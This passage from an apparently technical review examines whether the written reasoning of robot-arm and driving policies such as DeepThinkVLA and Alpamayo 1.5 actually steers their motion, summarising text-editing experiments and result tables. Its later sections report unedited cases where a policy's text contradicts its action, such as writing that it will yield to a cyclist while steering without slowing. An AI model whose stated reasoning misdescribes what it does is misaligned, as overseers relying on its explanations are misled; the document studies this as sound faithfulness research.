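| No effect | Takes the plate, as before | Not the text, at least in this scene |
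| Disruption | Fumbles, or changes course without going for the cup | The text, but not its meaning |
| Intended effect | Takes the cup | The meaning of the text |

Only the intended effect would let a person correct the robot by editing its text.

Evaluators have to record which object the arm reached for, because success rates can't always distinguish these outcomes. If only the plate counts as a success, disruption and the intended effect both count as failures. If either dish counts, the intended effect and no effect both count as successes.

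When the policy has an action expert, the researcher also has to keep the starting noise the same. In the two-cup example, an expert that ignores the text would switch cups in about half of the trials if it drew new noise each time.

Networks can also react to a change of wording that leaves the meaning intact. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, correct for this by subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. If D is the distance between two planned paths, then

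effect of meaning = D(edited text, original text) − D(paraphrase, original text)

If reversing the decision in the text moves a car's path by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.4 metres, the change in meaning accounts for only 0.1 metres. This difference measures the size of the effect but not its direction, so it can't show by itself that the car did what the new text implied.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful reasoning, which improves the policy's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. π0.5 and TacitVLA do about as well when the action expert doesn't read their current text. This is evidence about the text's usefulness, but it doesn't show whether an expert that does read the text follows it.

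Under this strict definition of faithfulness, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the policy must not be able to recover the original plan directly from the camera images. It isn't clear that a car should behave this way. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear when a child is standing in it, a policy that brakes anyway is unfaithful by this definition but much safer than one that follows the text.

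### Changing object names in DeepThinkVLA

DeepThinkVLA is a robot-arm policy with 2.9 billion parameters and no separate action expert. Before each chunk of ten commands, it describes the scene and its next step in text. The same decoder then produces the commands, with the images, the instruction and the new text in its context.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* replaced object names in the instruction, in the policy's text, or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The experiment used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. Each condition had 600 episodes, and success meant completing the original task.

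| Instruction | Text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Written from the renamed instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the policy received the same wrong instruction, but supplying correct text raised success by 47.8 points. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points. The images were compatible with every task in the suite, so only the supplied text identified the correct one. Disruption couldn't produce this result, because it wouldn't favour the correct goal over the other nine.

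Some of the gain might come from removing the wrong text rather than adding the correct text, since the researchers didn't test a renamed instruction with no text. That part is probably small, because the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded on only 9.8% of LIBERO-Goal trials.

Success recovered only to 38 points below normal, although the researchers had predicted before the run that it would end up 5 to 15 points below. Evidently, either the wrong instruction still influenced the motion or the conflict between the two texts itself reduced success.

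Renaming objects in the text lowered the score by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct. This second row is harder to interpret because the score doesn't show what the arm did when it failed. The researchers watched five of these episodes, all from the stove task. In the two failures, the text named cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm reached for it. In the three successes, the text named objects that weren't there. This suggests that the text directed the arm, but five episodes are too few to confirm it. An earlier comparison supports the same interpretation, because renaming objects did more harm than five other kinds of corruption, including replacing the text with random tokens. If the harm came mainly from disruption, random tokens should have done at least as much.

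### Correcting DeepThinkVLA's text

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and got a much less encouraging result. They used the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, always gave the policy the correct instruction, and ran the same 100 episodes with each of eight versions of the text.

| Text supplied | Task success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
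|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | 0% |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong about object identity | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong about positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| Wrong action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The last column covers the action chunks for which the researchers changed or removed the text, and gives the share in which the gripper command differed from the one in the original run. When they removed the text, the gripper command differed in 18.6% of those chunks, not 18.6% of episodes. The figure leaves out the other six numbers in each command, which move and rotate the arm. Each altered run also continued separately in the simulator, so reaching an object slightly earlier or later than before could alone change when the gripper closed.

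The motion depends on the text, but hardly on its meaning. Correcting the text changed the gripper command about as often as removing it, and replacing "grasp" with "release" changed the command less often than gibberish did. Karnik and colleagues also measured how much closer the gripper came to the target object. The largest change was 1.3 millimetres, and every confidence interval included zero. The robot completed its tasks about as often, and none of the differences in success was statistically significant. In the terms used above, altering the text mildly disrupted the motion.

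A larger test had the same result. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a partly written text would be correct, and used it to steer DeepThinkVLA's choice of words. The share of correct claims about what the gripper held rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 episodes, task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. With the new text, 68 episodes changed from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

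The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues always kept the instruction correct, so the policy could get its target from it. In the condition with the 47.8-point gain, only the text identified the target. The effect of altering the text also depends on the task. In earlier measurements for *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, renaming objects in the text lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three suites, where the scene reveals more of the task.

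This probably isn't the whole explanation. With the four suites weighted equally, renaming objects led to an average loss of about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues' interval for wrong object identity runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, which excludes a loss that large. The exact edits may also matter. One interpretation consistent with both studies is that DeepThinkVLA uses its text mostly as a second copy of the instruction. It would then take the target's name from the text but make little use of the statements about the gripper or the next action.

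### A driving model that follows its text in words

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The model is a single network built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. It performs two tasks, writing its reasoning before its answer in each. In one, it reads signs in an underground car park and writes a command such as "turn right". In the other, it outputs five waypoints for the car, encoded as tokens.

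The researchers replaced that reasoning in two ways. In the first, they gave every example the same fixed text, whose conclusion for the car-park task was that the car should turn right. In the second, they kept the model's own text but reversed words such as "left" and "right". The table gives the F1 score for commands, where 100% is perfect, and the average distance between the predicted and recorded waypoints.

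| Reasoning | Command score | Waypoint error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Fixed, mismatched text | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, directions reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

Lin and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning has a strong causal influence on decisions. The command scores support this, but a command is itself a few words of text. The waypoints are closer to motion, and they barely got worse. Reversing the text is a weaker test for waypoints, since the reasoning in that task often contains no direction words to reverse. The fixed text doesn't have this problem, because it was always an instruction to steer to the front right.

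A second measurement shows the same contrast. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding and recorded how the probability of the correct output changed. On average, after conversion from logarithms, the real reasoning made the correct command about 6 times as likely, but the correct waypoints only about 1.1 times as likely. The camera image mattered more for waypoints than the reasoning did, since using the real image instead of a black one made the correct waypoints about 1.6 times as likely.

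The network's attention did not reflect this difference. In both tasks, about 47% of it went to text and other tokens the network had already generated. A network can attend heavily to its own text and still produce nearly the same motion without it.

The most likely explanation is that the reasoning contains almost all the information needed to write the command but very little of what is needed to plan a path. The model can copy "turn right" from one sentence to the next, but it has to get the distances that determine the path's shape from the image.

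The same study shows that a single network can easily lose the dependence altogether. The researchers trained a model on a mix of examples, some with the reasoning first and some with the decision first. The trained model scored 71.7% on commands when it wrote the reasoning first and 74.0% when it wrote the decision first. They also trained versions of OpenVLA for a simulated robot arm. Success was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning before the action and 69.2% with reasoning after it, so here too text could be useful in training without steering the arm.

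Reversing the order so that the action tokens come first lets the explanation take them into account. A single network could therefore describe to a reader a movement it has already chosen. π0 can't do this because its attention mask prevents written text from attending to the action chunk. The scores above measure only the decisions and task success, so they don't show whether such descriptions are accurate.

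### Driving policies with separate motion modules

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test three driving policies that produce motion outside the language model. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, a diffusion-based action expert reads both the visual features and the keys and values of the written text. In ORION, a language model answers three questions about the scene, and the policy compresses the result into a single planning token for a separate planner. To check their method, the researchers removed each model's text and put the same text back, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

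Inserted text disrupted ORION's motion rather than directing it. The researchers took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another run. This shortened the distance the car planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. A text telling the car to accelerate made it brake.

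Comparing only ORION's text with its driving would have led to the opposite conclusion. Its written plan to speed up, slow down or hold its speed was compatible with its motion 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. The Alpamayo models scored far lower in some scenes, including 13% in one case, partly because they kept generating instructions to brake when the car was already moving very slowly.

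Alpamayo 1.5 nevertheless showed the intended effect. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and a text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes add up, and after 5.9 seconds of driving with the text about a car, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another route, the policy described speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts, but it finished all four when given the text about accelerating.

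These numbers may overstate the influence of text in normal driving. Alpamayo learned from recordings of real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues note that CARLA's unfamiliar images probably weaken its vision, so they treat the effect sizes as upper limits.

Karnik and colleagues found further evidence for the intended effect when they tested Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from real driving recordings. They steered its text the same way as DeepThinkVLA's. On 300 difficult clips, the steered model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total reduction in speed after those statements nearly tripled. The number of clips with a collision fell from 46 to 32. On the full set of 888 clips, the fall in collisions was small and could be due to chance.

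Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between reasoning and driving as weak in four policies: both Alpamayo models, ORION, and AutoVLA, a single network that predicts action tokens. Across benchmarks and architectures, changing the meaning of the text moved the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did.

This can be true of Alpamayo 1.5 while the CARLA results also hold. A car with no camera images can't tell where the road goes, so blanking the cameras should change its path greatly. Text that makes the car brake a little earlier will look weak by comparison, even if the car is doing just what the text implies. The comparison shows that vision matters more than text in these policies, which is probably how it should be, but it's a poor way to measure whether the text has enough effect to be useful.

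### Contradictions in text that nobody edited

Altering the text shows whether motion depends on it, but not how often the two disagree in ordinary use. Some of the same studies also measured that, and found considerable disagreement between text and motion produced by a single network.

Karnik and colleagues measured how the gripper's fingers moved in the chunk after each DeepThinkVLA text that mentioned grasping or releasing. About 81% of the texts did. The fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and moved by no more than 2 millimetres the remaining 76.1% of the time. When the text mentioned releasing, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

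Not all of this is text-motion divergence. A gripper that already holds a cup can't close much further, and an arm may need several chunks to reach the cup before it grasps anything. Some texts may also mention a release that comes at the end of a longer movement. But the 14.9% is harmless only if timing explains a large part of it.

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving planner that writes a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre and 24 waypoints as one output. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether the waypoints matched the text in about 20,000 new scenes. After training on recorded examples, the planner's waypoints matched its named manoeuvre in 60.1% of scenes and its justification in 43.2%. After further training that rewarded accurate paths, these figures rose to 73.6% and 59.1%. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators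 on these two judgments in about 88% of the cases where it could be scored. Its errors could shift the figures somewhat but are unlikely to account for mismatches in a quarter or more of all scenes.

In policies with a separate action expert, text and motion also diverge on unedited inputs. According to *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Alpamayo can give the same rationale in two ordinary scenes but plan to stop in only one. In one test, Foutter and colleagues added a cyclist to a driving image. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. The single-network planner, after being trained for accurate paths, wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

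### One network or two

The table classifies each policy whose text the researchers altered before it produced its motion.

| Policy | Where motion comes from | Effect of altered text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | Same network as the text | Intended effect for object names, mostly disruption for other claims |
| Li Auto's driving model | Same network as the text | Large for written commands, small for waypoints |
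| AutoVLA | Same network as the text | Small compared with blanking the cameras |
| ORION | Separate planner | Disruption |
| Alpamayo R1 | Separate action expert | 3 to 5 times weaker than in Alpamayo 1.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Separate action expert | Intended effect, but small compared with blanking the cameras |

Text and motion diverge in DeepThinkVLA and in Foutter and colleagues' planner, neither of which has a separate action expert, so a separate expert can't be the only cause. This happens because a single network can also learn to predict motion from the images and the instruction alone, and the usual loss doesn't reward agreement between text and motion.

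The separate designs also don't look clearly worse in these tests. Alpamayo 1.5 has a separate expert, and its motion follows edits to its text about as convincingly as that of any policy here. Foutter and colleagues tested both it and their single-network planner by adding hazards to 66 driving images and counting how often the text and the path both responded appropriately and for the same reason. This happened 4.6% of the time with Alpamayo 1.5 and 4.5% with the planner trained for accurate paths, or about three scenes each. These are too few successes to reveal much about either design, and most of the failures probably came from not reacting to the hazard at all.

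The two Alpamayo models have the same layout, but the text had 3 to 5 times as much influence in the newer one, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine how much the text matters. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning aimed at making text and action agree, although they say the newer model also has a stronger backbone and more training data. Manalu and colleagues, however, describe the extra reinforcement learning as the only difference between the models.

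None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, compares a single network with a separate expert while keeping the backbone and training data the same. DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 differ in almost every way, including whether they control an arm or a car. Manalu and colleagues put both kinds of policy through the same tests, but had to use models with different backbones and styles of reasoning. A separate expert could still make divergence more common, for instance by choosing between targets using noise that the language head can't read, and these experiments would not have detected the effect.

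The experiments suggest that sharing weights matters less than it might seem. In Li Auto's model, writing the text and decisions in a different order stopped the text from influencing the decisions, with no change to the weights. Alpamayo's action expert has its own weights, but it reads the text before it plans, and the text can make the car brake.
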